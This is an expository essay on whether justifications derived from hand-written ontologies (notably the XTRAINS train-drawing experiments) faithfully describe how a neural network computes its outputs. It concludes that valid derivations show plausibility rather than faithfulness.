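# Whether justifications drawn from a chosen background theory are faithful to a neural network

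## How does a background theory justify a network's output?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research on finding intelligible reasons for the outputs of AI systems. In some logic-based methods, researchers take a trained neural network, read from its internal state which human concepts are present, and derive its output from those concepts using a theory of the subject that people wrote beforehand. Suppose a network labels a drawing of a train as "type B". The explanation is that the train is long, that it is a freight train, and that long freight trains are of type B. Anyone can check that the conclusion follows, but a valid derivation does not show whether the network arrived at its output in that way.

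The easiest version of the method to follow is in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2021), which uses drawings of this kind. Explaining it requires a few terms from machine learning and logic.

### Networks, activations and probes

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. An image enters the first layer as pixel values. In the networks discussed here, a single unit at the end outputs a yes or no for whether the image belongs to a certain class. Training adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled examples until the outputs agree with the labels. Nobody assigns a meaning to the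 units in between, and an activation of 0.7 in the middle of the network doesn't correspond to a word in any human language.

A probe offers a way around this. It is a second, much smaller classifier that takes the first network's activations as input and estimates whether some property is present, such as a circle somewhere in the picture. To build one, a researcher runs images labeled for that property through the first network, records the activations, and trains the small classifier to predict the labels from them. Training the probe does not change the first network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call the network under study the main network and their probes mapping networks.

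Concepts found in this way are an obvious place to apply logic. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes them as a natural link between learning and reasoning, because a reasoning system can work with the concepts a network uses once someone has identified them.

### Description logic

The reasoning system in this case works on statements in a description logic, a formal language for describing how classes of things relate to one another. Most description logics are fragments of first-order logic, restricted enough that an algorithm can always determine whether one statement follows from others. In this field, an ontology is a theory of some domain written in a description logic. OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, is based on description logics.

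Classes such as Train, Wagon and LongTrain are called concepts. Relations between individuals are called roles. For example, the role *has* relates a train to each of its wagons. Concepts and roles can be combined into further concepts. A ⊓ B covers everything that is both A and B, A ⊔ B covers everything that is A or B or both, and ¬A covers everything that is not A. ∃has.FreightWagon covers everything with at least one freight wagon, (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) everything with two or more, and ∀has.EmptyWagon everything that has nothing except empty wagons. Concepts can also be related in statements, where A ⊑ B means that every A is a B, and A ≡ B means that A and B cover exactly the same things.

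An ontology has two parts. The TBox (T for terminology) holds general axioms about concepts, and people usually think of it as fixed. The ABox (A for assertions) holds facts about particular individuals, which may change from case to case. For example, LongTrain(i₁) means that the individual i₁ is a long train. Description logics treat a fact missing from the ABox as unknown, not false, so a denial needs its own entry, such as ¬PassengerTrain(i₁).

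A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every possible situation where all the statements in the set are true. Logicians write this relation as ⊨, and a reasoner is a program that checks whether it holds.

### The trains and their ontology

The drawings come from XTRAINS, a collection of 500,000 computer-generated images, each 152 pixels square. De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite describe it in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (2020). J. Larson and R. S. Michalski had already used little trains in 1977 as a puzzle for programs that learn rules from examples. Every XTRAINS image shows one locomotive and up to four wagons in front of a fragment of a photograph. The wagons differ in length, walls, roof, number of wheels and load, which is represented by geometric figures. The generator also tilts the trains and leaves out up to a tenth of their pixels.

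With the images comes an ontology. A wagon with at least one circle inside is a passenger car. A wagon with other figures inside is a freight wagon, and a reinforced car has two lines for each wall. On top of these concepts sit kinds of train, and on top of those sit three types, A, B and C, which correspond to nothing in real railways. The axioms that matter most are these:

| Axiom | In words |
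|---|---|
| TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain | Type A trains are the war trains and the empty trains |
| TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain | Type B trains are the passenger trains and the long freight trains |
| TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain | Type C trains are the rural trains and the mixed trains |
| LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain | Long freight trains are the trains that are both long and freight |
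| (≥ 2 has.LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊑ LongTrain | Two long wagons, or three wagons of any length, make a long train |
| (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon) ⊑ FreightTrain | Two freight wagons make a freight train |
| ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊓ LongWagon) ⊔ (≥ 2 has.PassengerCar) ⊑ PassengerTrain | One long passenger car, or two passenger cars, make a passenger train |
| ∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ WarTrain | A reinforced car and a passenger car make a war train |
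| ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊓ ∃has.(PassengerCar ⊔ FreightWagon) ⊓ ¬∃has.LongWagon ⊑ RuralTrain | An empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagon make a rural train |

Each image has 39 yes-or-no attributes, including TypeB and attributes for roof shape. Some come directly from the image generator, and others, such as LongTrain, come from running a reasoner over the ontology. The axioms are therefore true of these trains by construction. Few real-world subjects have this advantage, and it matters when interpreting the scores.

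### From a picture to a set of facts

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three main networks, one for each type. All three were convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, but their architectures differed. Each learned from 25,000 images, half of them showing its type, and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 new images. The networks were trained only on labels for the type, without the labels for freight wagons or long trains and without the ontology.

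The next step is to choose a theory. One can use a published ontology if it covers the domain and contains a concept that corresponds to the network's output. Otherwise, one has to write an ontology. For the trains, the two researchers wrote their own, with concepts of "the kind that humans would know about and expect". A more comprehensive ontology allows more detailed justifications, but either way, one chooses the ontology before anyone has looked at what the network does inside.

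An ontology may contain hundreds of concepts, and training a probe for each would be wasteful, so a relevance test selects the ones worth probing for. A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂ if C₂ does not follow from some set of facts but does follow, without contradiction, once C₁ is added to them. For example, knowing only that x is a freight train does not imply TypeB(x), but also knowing that x is a long train does, so LongTrain is relevant to the type B network. The shape of a wagon's roof is not relevant to any of the three types. Relevance depends only on the ontology, so one can compute it without training a network.

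Each mapping network handles one concept and is tiny, with either a single unit or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 units. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained each on 800 labelled images and used another 200 to choose between the two designs. At first the input was every activation in the last, fully connected part of the main network, more than 10,000 numbers. A search procedure that discards the least useful inputs step by step cut this to about 5% on average, and to four activations out of 10,480 for the concept WarTrain. With these reduced inputs, the mapping networks classified roughly 93 to 99% of test images correctly for their concepts.

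The main network processes a new picture and produces an output and a pattern of activations. The mapping networks take these activations and output a yes or a no for each concept. Each yes goes into the ABox as a fact, and each no as a negated fact. The reasoner then uses these facts and the background theory to justify the main network's output.

### What counts as a justification

The definition is short. Let the ontology be O = ⟨T, A⟩, with T the axioms of the TBox and A whatever facts the ABox already contains. Let A′ be the facts from the mapping networks, and let φ be the statement that expresses the main network's output, for instance TypeB(i₁). Put everything together in O′ = ⟨T, A ∪ A′⟩. A justification for φ is then a subset J of O′ that meets two conditions:

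- J ⊨ φ, so the statements in J are enough to entail the output;
- for every proper subset J′ ⊂ J, J′ ⊭ φ, so no statement in J is superfluous.

A set of statements is minimal here if removing any statement from it would break the entailment. It need not be the shortest possible set, so a set of two statements and a set of five can both be minimal. One output may have several justifications, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one of them.

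It also contains no condition on how the main network computes. The network enters through φ and A′, and the two conditions concern entailment between statements.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite work through one image, i₁, a type B train that the main network classifies correctly. So φ = TypeB(i₁). Before anyone consults the activations, the ontology allows a single inference from this output: the train is either a passenger train or a long freight train, and there is no telling which. The mapping networks for three concepts then supply the following facts:

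{ ¬PassengerTrain(i₁), LongTrain(i₁), FreightTrain(i₁) }

The justification consists of two of these facts and two axioms:

1. LongTrain(i₁)
2. FreightTrain(i₁)
3. LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain
4. TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain

By 1 and 2, i₁ is both a long train and a freight train, so by 3 it is a long freight train. By 4, every long freight train is of type B, so TypeB(i₁) follows. The set is also minimal. If 1 or 2 is removed, the train need not fall under LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain. Without 3, nothing connects the two facts to LongFreightTrain, and without 4, nothing connects LongFreightTrain to TypeB. In English, the justification is that this train is of type B because it is long and carries freight, and long freight trains are of type B.

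The third fact, ¬PassengerTrain(i₁), is in the ABox but is not part of the justification. Type B is an "or", so only one side needs to hold, and the negated fact rules out the other side. If the mapping network for PassengerTrain had returned yes, there would have been a second justification, made of PassengerTrain(i₁) and axiom 4 alone. It would have been half as long as the first and just as minimal, and the user would have had two explanations for one output. If the mapping network for LongTrain had wrongly returned no, with the other two unchanged, these axioms would have yielded no justification at all, although the main network's output would have been the same.

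The derivation also uses only part of each axiom. Both axioms are equivalences, but the derivation needs only one direction of each: that long freight trains are of type B, and that trains that are both long and freight trains are long freight trains. It doesn't use the claim that nothing else is of type B, but the justification still includes both axioms in full.

### How often the justifications were correct

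For the evaluation, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took 1,000 images per main network, all of the type that the network was to recognise, and four mapping networks for each. An existing algorithm for finding minimal sets of axioms then searched for justifications. Each image fell into one of four groups, with these shares:

| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct, some not | None correct | No justification found |
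|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Type B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Type C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

In a later talk, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, rounded this to 90% correct.

A justification counted as correct if it used only concepts that the mapping networks had extracted correctly, meaning that its facts matched the image's labels. A mapping network could err by reporting a concept that was absent or by missing one that was present. Missing a concept does harm because the concept then enters the ABox as a negated fact, and some axioms have a negation among their conditions. For example, if a network misses a long wagon, a train can wrongly qualify as a rural train. When no justification was found, the cause might again be a misread concept, or the four concepts might have been a poor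 choice for that image.

The score therefore tests only the facts in a justification. The axioms are true of every train in XTRAINS by construction, and the derivation is valid because a reasoner produced it, so a justification whose facts match the labels cannot be marked wrong. If a type B network reached its output through some other regularity in the pictures, but a mapping network could still identify long trains and freight trains from its activations, it would get the same 94.2%. The high scores are good evidence that the justifications describe the trains in the pictures, but they don't show whether the two axioms in the example correspond to anything in the network.

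Some of the justifications also contain less information than the worked example suggests. For type A, two of the four mapped concepts were WarTrain and EmptyTrain, which are directly below TypeA in the ontology. A complete justification can therefore consist of one fact (this is a war train) and one axiom (war trains are of type A). This justification is minimal and correct, but it includes nothing about reinforced walls or passengers. The same is true of RuralTrain and MixedTrain for type C.

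In the worked example, the output TypeB(i₁) comes from the main network. The facts LongTrain(i₁) and FreightTrain(i₁) also come from it, though less directly, since people chose the two concepts and supplied the labelled images from which the mapping networks learned them. The axioms, which turn these two separate facts into a reason for the output, come from people alone. The method neither extracts them from the network nor checks them against it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite present their justifications only as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its result.

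In settings less controlled than the trains, the two researchers expect more wrong and missing justifications, and sometimes facts that contradict the ontology. They mention known techniques for handling these problems but did not try them. Examples are adding the fewest facts needed to make the output derivable, or removing the fewest needed to restore consistency. Both would change the facts, which are the network's contribution to the justification, to fit the theory.

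### Later systems on the same recipe

Before the 2021 paper on trains, *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) proposed using background knowledge from the web to explain how a network classifies its inputs. It was, by its own description, a conceptual sketch with very preliminary experiments, and it left hidden units for future work. The 2021 paper added the step through the activations. A dissertation from the same year, *Neural and Symbolic AI*, applied that step to two image classification problems instead of one.

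The most direct descendant of this method is Agafonov and Ponomarev's *RevelioNN*, an open software library. It works with convolutional networks that answer a yes-or-no question and are built in PyTorch, a common programming framework. A user can train one mapping network per concept, as in 2021, or a single larger one that extracts all the concepts together. The main change is that the reasoning now uses probabilities. Each extracted concept keeps the probability its mapping network gave it, a reasoner for probabilistic ontologies computes a degree of confidence for every justification, and the user receives a ranked list. The original definition has no such ranking for the justifications of one output, but the ranking reflects the probabilities that the mapping networks assign to the facts.

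Agafonov and Ponomarev's example has the same structure as the type B train. The software extracts Star and Ellipse from a picture of geometric figures. One axiom places anything with both figures under a concept named EllStar, and another places EllStar under the class C1, which was the main network's output. They conclude that ontological reasoning confirmed the prediction. The reasoning does confirm that the label fits the picture, given the axioms. They also state the assumption that the relevant concepts suffice to deduce the target class reliably, which the trains satisfy by design. They also tried photographs of pizzas, with a class for pizzas that have either meat (bacon or pepperoni) or vegetables (tomatoes and onions).

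Labelling takes the most work in this method, because someone has to mark hundreds of images for every concept. Patronilo's (2025) master's thesis, *Justifying the Output of Neural Networks by Guiding the Training with Ontologies*, tries to do without these labels. It trains a new network in two parts, where the first identifies concepts in the image and the second uses them to produce the answer. The identified concepts are then used to build justifications based on an ontology. The thesis compares the results with those of mapping networks. The drawback is that the justification concerns the new network, whereas mapping networks try to explain an existing network without replacing it.

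Papi's *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, a research proposal from a 2025 symposium, also uses an ontology but connects its concepts to the input data instead of to activations. An expert might specify, for example, that every record whose first two attributes sum to at most 3 describes a student. An explanation is then a formula in the ontology's vocabulary that covers the case being explained and no case that the classifier puts in a different class. Unlike the 2021 definition, this ties the explanation to the classifier's behaviour across many inputs, but it involves nothing inside the model.

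Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, cite the mapping of activations to ontology concepts as earlier work and use a related method. Their program searches for logical expressions, built from measured image properties such as texture and edges, that characterise when a single hidden unit is active. It then tests each expression on images that were not used in the search. Of 48,013 pairs of unit and property, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. People again chose the vocabulary, but here a description can fail to match the activations, and most did. However, a description of when one unit is active is not a reason for the network's output.

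De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite returned to the trains in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, presented in October 2025. They used the type A network with the same ontology and definition of relevance, but this time they changed the activations instead of only reading them.

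## In what sense is such a justification a rationalisation?

In 2021, when de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite were only reading activations, they ended their paper by warning that the justifications are "not necessarily a representation of how neural networks really reach their outputs". They compared the process to the way people make a choice and try to rationalise it only when someone else demands a reason.

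Elsewhere, the same paper makes a stronger claim. Its introduction calls for a language for describing the reasoning that led a network to its output, and its discussion of the train i₁ links the classification to its two facts with the word "because". A reader who stops there will take LongTrain and FreightTrain to be the causes of the output. Whether that reading is fair depends on which of two senses of "rationalise" is meant.

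### Reasons that cause and reasons found afterwards

In the philosophy of action, a rationalisation is an explanation that gives a person's own reason for doing something. Donald Davidson, who used the word this way in 1963, held that such a reason consists of an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man who wants bread crosses the road, believing that the bakery is on the other side. He also wants to avoid a neighbour. Either wish makes the crossing reasonable, but he may have acted on only one of them. Davidson argued that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to act. A rationalisation in this sense is therefore a causal explanation, and it is wrong if it gives a reason that the man had but that did not cause him to cross.

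A neural network's output can also have a different cause from the one given in its justification, even without wishes or beliefs. Mapping networks may correctly identify LongTrain and FreightTrain from the network's activations when something else in the picture produced the output.

In psychology and in everyday speech, to rationalise a decision usually means to find good reasons for it afterwards, whether or not those reasons influenced it. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

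Nisbett and Wilson's account of such answers is close to the method used on the trains. They proposed that people explain a response by applying a theory they already hold about what causes such responses, not by consulting a memory of the process. Under such a theory, sheerness and weave are plausible reasons for liking stockings, but their place on a table is not. Nisbett and Wilson thought that explanations typically go wrong because people apply a reasonable theory to a case that had other causes, not because most of these theories are false. The trains ontology could fail in the same way.

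Another study, by Nisbett and Bellows, suggests a way to tell insight from theory. Participants read a job applicant's file, judged her on four qualities and reported which details had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated from short descriptions how such details would influence a judgement. The two sets of answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Both groups were accurate about what influenced judgements of her intelligence but inaccurate about what influenced the other judgements, such as how likeable she seemed. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is not evidence of access to the process if an outsider could have been as accurate. By that standard, the justification for i₁ reveals little about the network, because anyone with the picture, the ontology and the output could write the same four statements.

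Scholars still dispute how much the stocking study shows. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies do not show that people could never report such causes accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite the case confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and introspection with reasoning and retrospection. These objections concern how well people know their own minds, but the comparison with neural networks requires only the weaker point that an intelligible reason can leave out a factor that influenced the choice.

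De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's comparison uses the psychological sense, so calling their justifications rationalisations is a claim about evidence. The network may have combined length and freight as the axioms do, but the derivation gives no reason to think so.

### Rationalisation as a method

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had already used the word for a technique of their own. *Rationalization* defines AI rationalisation as explaining a system's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way. The researchers tested the technique on Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog past cars and then across floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, producing 225 remarks, each paired with a move. The researchers used these pairs to build a grammar that generated training sentences, then trained a neural network to produce a sentence from a move and the positions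 before and after it. None of these inputs describes how the program playing the game chose its move.

Then 53 participants watched three robots act identically in a disguised version of the game. One robot gave rationalisations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numerical values. Participants found the rationalising robot the most satisfying, and one participant felt able to get into its mind. Since the robots acted identically, the preference can only have come from differences in what they said or displayed.

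The group later replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation" in *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. They still held that a rationale need not reveal the true decision process. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) calls the first phase of the work a success because the rationales were accurate, in the sense that they suited the situation in the game, and people found them satisfactory.

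The trains method draws more on the system it explains, because its facts come from the main network. But people supply its axioms, just as the players supplied their remarks.

### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Training a program on human explanations, as was done for Frogger, is meant to make its explanations plausible, but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

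Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who need the explanation do not already understand how the model reached its output. They can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how someone would sensibly reach that output.

Measuring whether an explanation makes people better at their work doesn't show whether it is faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decision.

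Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against human-supplied labels, which is how de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite scored their justifications. Suppose the type B network is shown a long freight train, misclassifies the hexagons in its wagons as circles, and outputs type B because it classifies the train as a passenger train. A faithful explanation would include PassengerTrain, so the scoring would mark it incorrect. A justification from LongTrain and FreightTrain would count as correct, although it omits the error that produced the output. The 94.2% for the type B network therefore measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

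Another of the 2021 checks has a similar limit. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across 100 pictures and recorded how the output of each of twelve mapping networks changed. They judged the resulting maps by eye and could make sense of them in 94% of the images. In one example, the output for "passenger car" fell when the square covered the wagon with the circle. This is good evidence that the mapping networks respond to the right parts of a picture, but it does not show what the main network does with the same information.

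A test of faithfulness must be one that a convincing explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets this condition, and cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018) for the point that a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after the model's weights are randomised. The axioms in a justification for a train would be the same whatever the weights were, so the derivation alone cannot test whether they are faithful to the network.

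Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, the axiom about long freight trains might describe the network well on most freight trains but badly on trains that carry both freight and passengers.

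### Five claims about the network

"Faithful" can still mean several things when the explanation is a logical derivation. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) found a related ambiguity in the research they reviewed, where it was unclear whether explanations should help people understand the model or act in the field where they use it. Someone who reads the justification for i₁ as an account of the model could take it to make any of five claims.

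| Claim | What it means for the type B network |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The theory and the network give the same output for the same trains |
| Readability | Mapping networks can read the theory's concepts from the activations |
| Use | The network relies on those concepts to produce its output |
| Dependence | Changing one concept inside the network changes the others, and the output, as the axioms require |
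| Correspondence | The network goes through the steps of the derivation, from LongTrain and FreightTrain to LongFreightTrain and from there to TypeB |

Holmberg and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between asking "What if I see?" and "What if I do?" Observing the network is enough to test agreement and readability. Establishing use or dependence requires changing the network's activations and observing the effects, and establishing correspondence requires doing this for the intermediate steps as well.

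The type B network agrees with the theory almost completely, since its labels follow from the ontology and its accuracy of about 99% is therefore also its rate of agreement. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers who treat such agreement as faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can fail. Suppose the image generator had put a small white dot on the locomotive of every type B train and on no other. A network could detect the dot and match the axioms on every picture, while its later layers held no information about length or cargo. A mapping network for LongTrain could then do no better than guess from the presence of the dot, so readability would fail despite perfect agreement. The real type B network shows a milder version of this problem. Its activations gave less accurate readings of whether a train has a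 long wagon, although that concept is relevant to type B. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to the concept being of little use to the network once it had LongTrain and PassengerTrain.

A mapping network can also read a concept that the original network doesn't use. Suppose some units in the type B network become more active as a train gets longer, because a longer train covers more of the background, but every weight leading from these units towards the output is zero. A mapping network could read LongTrain from them with high accuracy, but switching them off wouldn't change the output. The same question arises in practice with the type C network, where a mapping network was able to read LongTrain even though the ontology makes it irrelevant to type C. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to a bias in the data, since most type C trains in the images are long. The mapping network's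 accuracy doesn't show whether the type C network relied on length as a shortcut or registered it without using it.

Even a network that uses the right concepts may lack the dependence between them that the theory describes. Under one axiom, every train with three wagons is a long train. Suppose the type B network counts wagons, separately estimates length from the distance between the first wheel and the last, and lets both results affect its output. In ordinary pictures the two results agree, because a third wagon moves the last wheel further back. If a researcher changes the wagon count inside the network from two to three without changing the picture, the axiom requires LongTrain to become true. But the network's length estimate does not change, because it does not depend on the count.

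The remaining gap, between dependence and correspondence, comes from the fact that different calculations can give the same results. If P, L and F stand for PassengerTrain, LongTrain and FreightTrain, the ontology's condition for type B is

P ⊔ (L ⊓ F).

A network could instead check whether the train is passenger or long, check whether it is passenger or freight, and require both:

(P ⊔ L) ⊓ (P ⊔ F).

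The two expressions are equivalent because they agree on every combination of the three concepts. For example, i₁ is long and freight but not passenger, and both give type B. If a researcher switches LongTrain off, L ⊓ F fails in one and P ⊔ L fails in the other, so both give "not type B". The output of such a network would respond to each change as the axioms require, but the network would never compute whether the train is a long freight train, which is the middle step of the justification. A researcher who changed only these three concepts and watched only the output could not distinguish it from a network that does compute that step.

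## Why can a theory give the right output without describing the computation?

A network that checks P ⊔ (L ⊓ F) and a network that checks (P ⊔ L) ⊓ (P ⊔ F) give the same label to every train. The pair illustrates a general argument about justifications drawn from a background theory:

1. Whether a set of statements entails an output depends only on the statements, not on what caused the output.
2. People chose the axioms without consulting the network.
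3. Two theories can entail the same output for every input and still derive it through different intermediate concepts.
4. Therefore, a valid derivation of the network's output does not show that the network made that derivation.

Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one theory and can't settle which is true.

### Entailment and causes

Suppose a rooster has just crowed, and the sun always rises within an hour of the rooster's crow. It follows that the sun will rise within the hour. Both statements can be true and neither is superfluous, so together they meet the definition of a justification, but the crowing doesn't make the sun rise. Holmberg and colleagues mention the rooster to show what a causal model adds to an observed regularity. They also compare explanations of networks with Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model,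 in which one explains an event by deriving it from a general law and particular facts. In their view, a trained network offers associations between data and labels but lacks the deductive part. In the trains method, people supply that part.

A theory can also give the right output for a broken network without describing its computation. Suppose a fault fixes the final unit of the type B network at "yes" for every picture. The earlier layers respond to i₁ as before, so the mapping networks still output LongTrain and FreightTrain. The type B network's output is still TypeB(i₁), and the same four statements entail it. The justification is therefore unchanged, although the fault alone now determines the output.

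The axioms might still match the computation if they had been passed on to the network. This could only have happened through the type labels used in training, which follow from the ontology, and each picture's label is just a yes or no. If someone had computed the 25,000 training labels from (P ⊔ L) ⊓ (P ⊔ F) instead of from the ontology's axioms, every label would have been the same. With the same starting weights and the same order of pictures, training would then have produced the same network. The labels therefore could not have favoured one way of combining the concepts over another, although the architecture or the training procedure may have.

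### Two theories of type B

Theory 1 is the ontology's own account of type B, with X as a short name for LongFreightTrain:

- X ≡ L ⊓ F
- TypeB ≡ P ⊔ X

Theory 2 has two other concepts in place of X. Y covers the trains that are passenger or long, and Z covers the trains that are passenger or freight:

- Y ≡ P ⊔ L
- Z ≡ P ⊔ F
- TypeB ≡ Y ⊓ Z

A train may or may not fall under each of P, L and F, which gives eight combinations. In the table, 1 means the train falls under the concept and 0 means it does not.

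| P | L | F | X | TypeB in theory 1 | Y | Z | TypeB in theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The theories agree on TypeB in all eight rows, five of which satisfy it, but their intermediate columns differ. X holds in two rows, while Y and Z hold in six each, so the theories don't merely use different names for the same intermediate results. Negating X doesn't make it match Y or Z either, because the six rows where X fails are not the six where Y holds or the six where Z holds.

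The train i₁ is long and freight but not passenger, which is the fourth row. Each theory yields a justification for TypeB(i₁):

| From theory 1 | From theory 2 |
|---|---|
| L(i₁) | L(i₁) |
| F(i₁) | F(i₁) |
| X ≡ L ⊓ F | Y ≡ P ⊔ L |
| TypeB ≡ P ⊔ X | Z ≡ P ⊔ F |
| | TypeB ≡ Y ⊓ Z |

In theory 2, i₁ falls under Y because it is long, L(i₁), and under Z because it is freight, F(i₁), and trains that fall under both are of type B. This justification is minimal because deriving TypeB(i₁) requires both facts and all three axioms. Both theories' justifications rest on the same two facts, so the 2021 scoring would mark both as correct. The axioms of the two theories can be combined in one ontology without contradiction, and a program that searches for minimal sets would then return both justifications for the same picture.

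Actual pictures rule out even fewer theories than the table does. Suppose that no wagon counts as both a passenger car and a freight wagon, and that the ontology lists every way for a train to qualify as passenger or freight. A train that is both then needs at least three wagons, two of them for freight, and any train with three wagons is long. The row with P and F but without L therefore never appears in a picture, so a theory can give either answer there. For example, a theory could say that a train is type B if it is long and either passenger or freight, or if it is passenger but not freight. This theory contradicts the ontology in that one row but agrees with the label of every picture.

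### A network with a lookup table

A third network could answer without determining whether the train falls under any of the intermediate concepts X, Y or Z. Suppose its early layers determine P, L and F, and its last stage stores eight answers, one for each row of the table. For i₁, it retrieves the answer stored under "not passenger, long, freight", which is yes.

The mapping networks would extract the same three facts from this network, and its output would be the same. It would therefore receive the same two justifications as a network built on theory 1 or theory 2. Each justification would include at least one intermediate concept that the network doesn't compute.

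The type B network classifies new drawings well, which it couldn't do with a table that stored one answer per training image. Its eight-row table works on new drawings as well as its early layers recognise the three concepts. Success on new drawings therefore rules out a table of memorised pictures but not the eight-row table.

### How many theories fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 56 different ways to write XOR using AND, OR and negation in formulas at most three levels deep.

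They then removed units and connections from the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they searched for ways to interpret its units as logic gates whose values were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit. This consistency requirement is stricter than the standard a justification for a train has to meet, because X is never compared with an activation. Two formulas for XOR even passed a test that involves changing the activations, which bears on how far experiments can decide between interpretations.

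The number of alternatives depends on the network and its task. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. It fell as they trained one network to compute more logic gates at once, up to four. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. These are toy problems, and they accept that large models might behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size has to show why.

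Training a network on labels does not require it to use the shortest description that people can write. Theory 1 is simpler than theory 2, with two axioms instead of three, but that does not show that the network uses theory 1. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

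### Coordinates and grammars

In 2021, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite considered how far their justifications depend on the choice of ontology, and answered by comparing ontologies to coordinate systems. People can understand a geometric phenomenon without knowing any coordinate system. Once they learn Cartesian coordinates, which locate a point by its distances along two axes, they can explain the phenomenon in those terms. If they had learned polar coordinates instead, they could explain it using a distance from the centre and an angle. Both explanations would be meaningful and plausible, but probably neither would literally match what they had understood beforehand. Leite and colleagues raised the same question in their talk, using spherical coordinates as the alternative.

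The point (3, 4) lies on the circle of radius 5 around the origin. In Cartesian coordinates, this follows from 3² + 4² = 25. In polar coordinates, the point's distance from the origin is already given as 5, so no calculation is needed. The two derivations reach the same conclusion through different quantities, as theories 1 and 2 do.

But the choice of coordinates for describing a circle is a matter of convenience because a circle doesn't calculate anything. If a machine decides whether points lie on the circle without squaring two numbers and adding them, a derivation in Cartesian coordinates is wrong about its steps. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite move from explaining a geometric phenomenon to explaining "our internal mental processes", where a description can no longer be chosen for convenience. Méloux and colleagues draw a similar parallel with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations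 of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. With neural networks, researchers have more evidence for choosing between descriptions, because they can record and alter the intermediate quantities.

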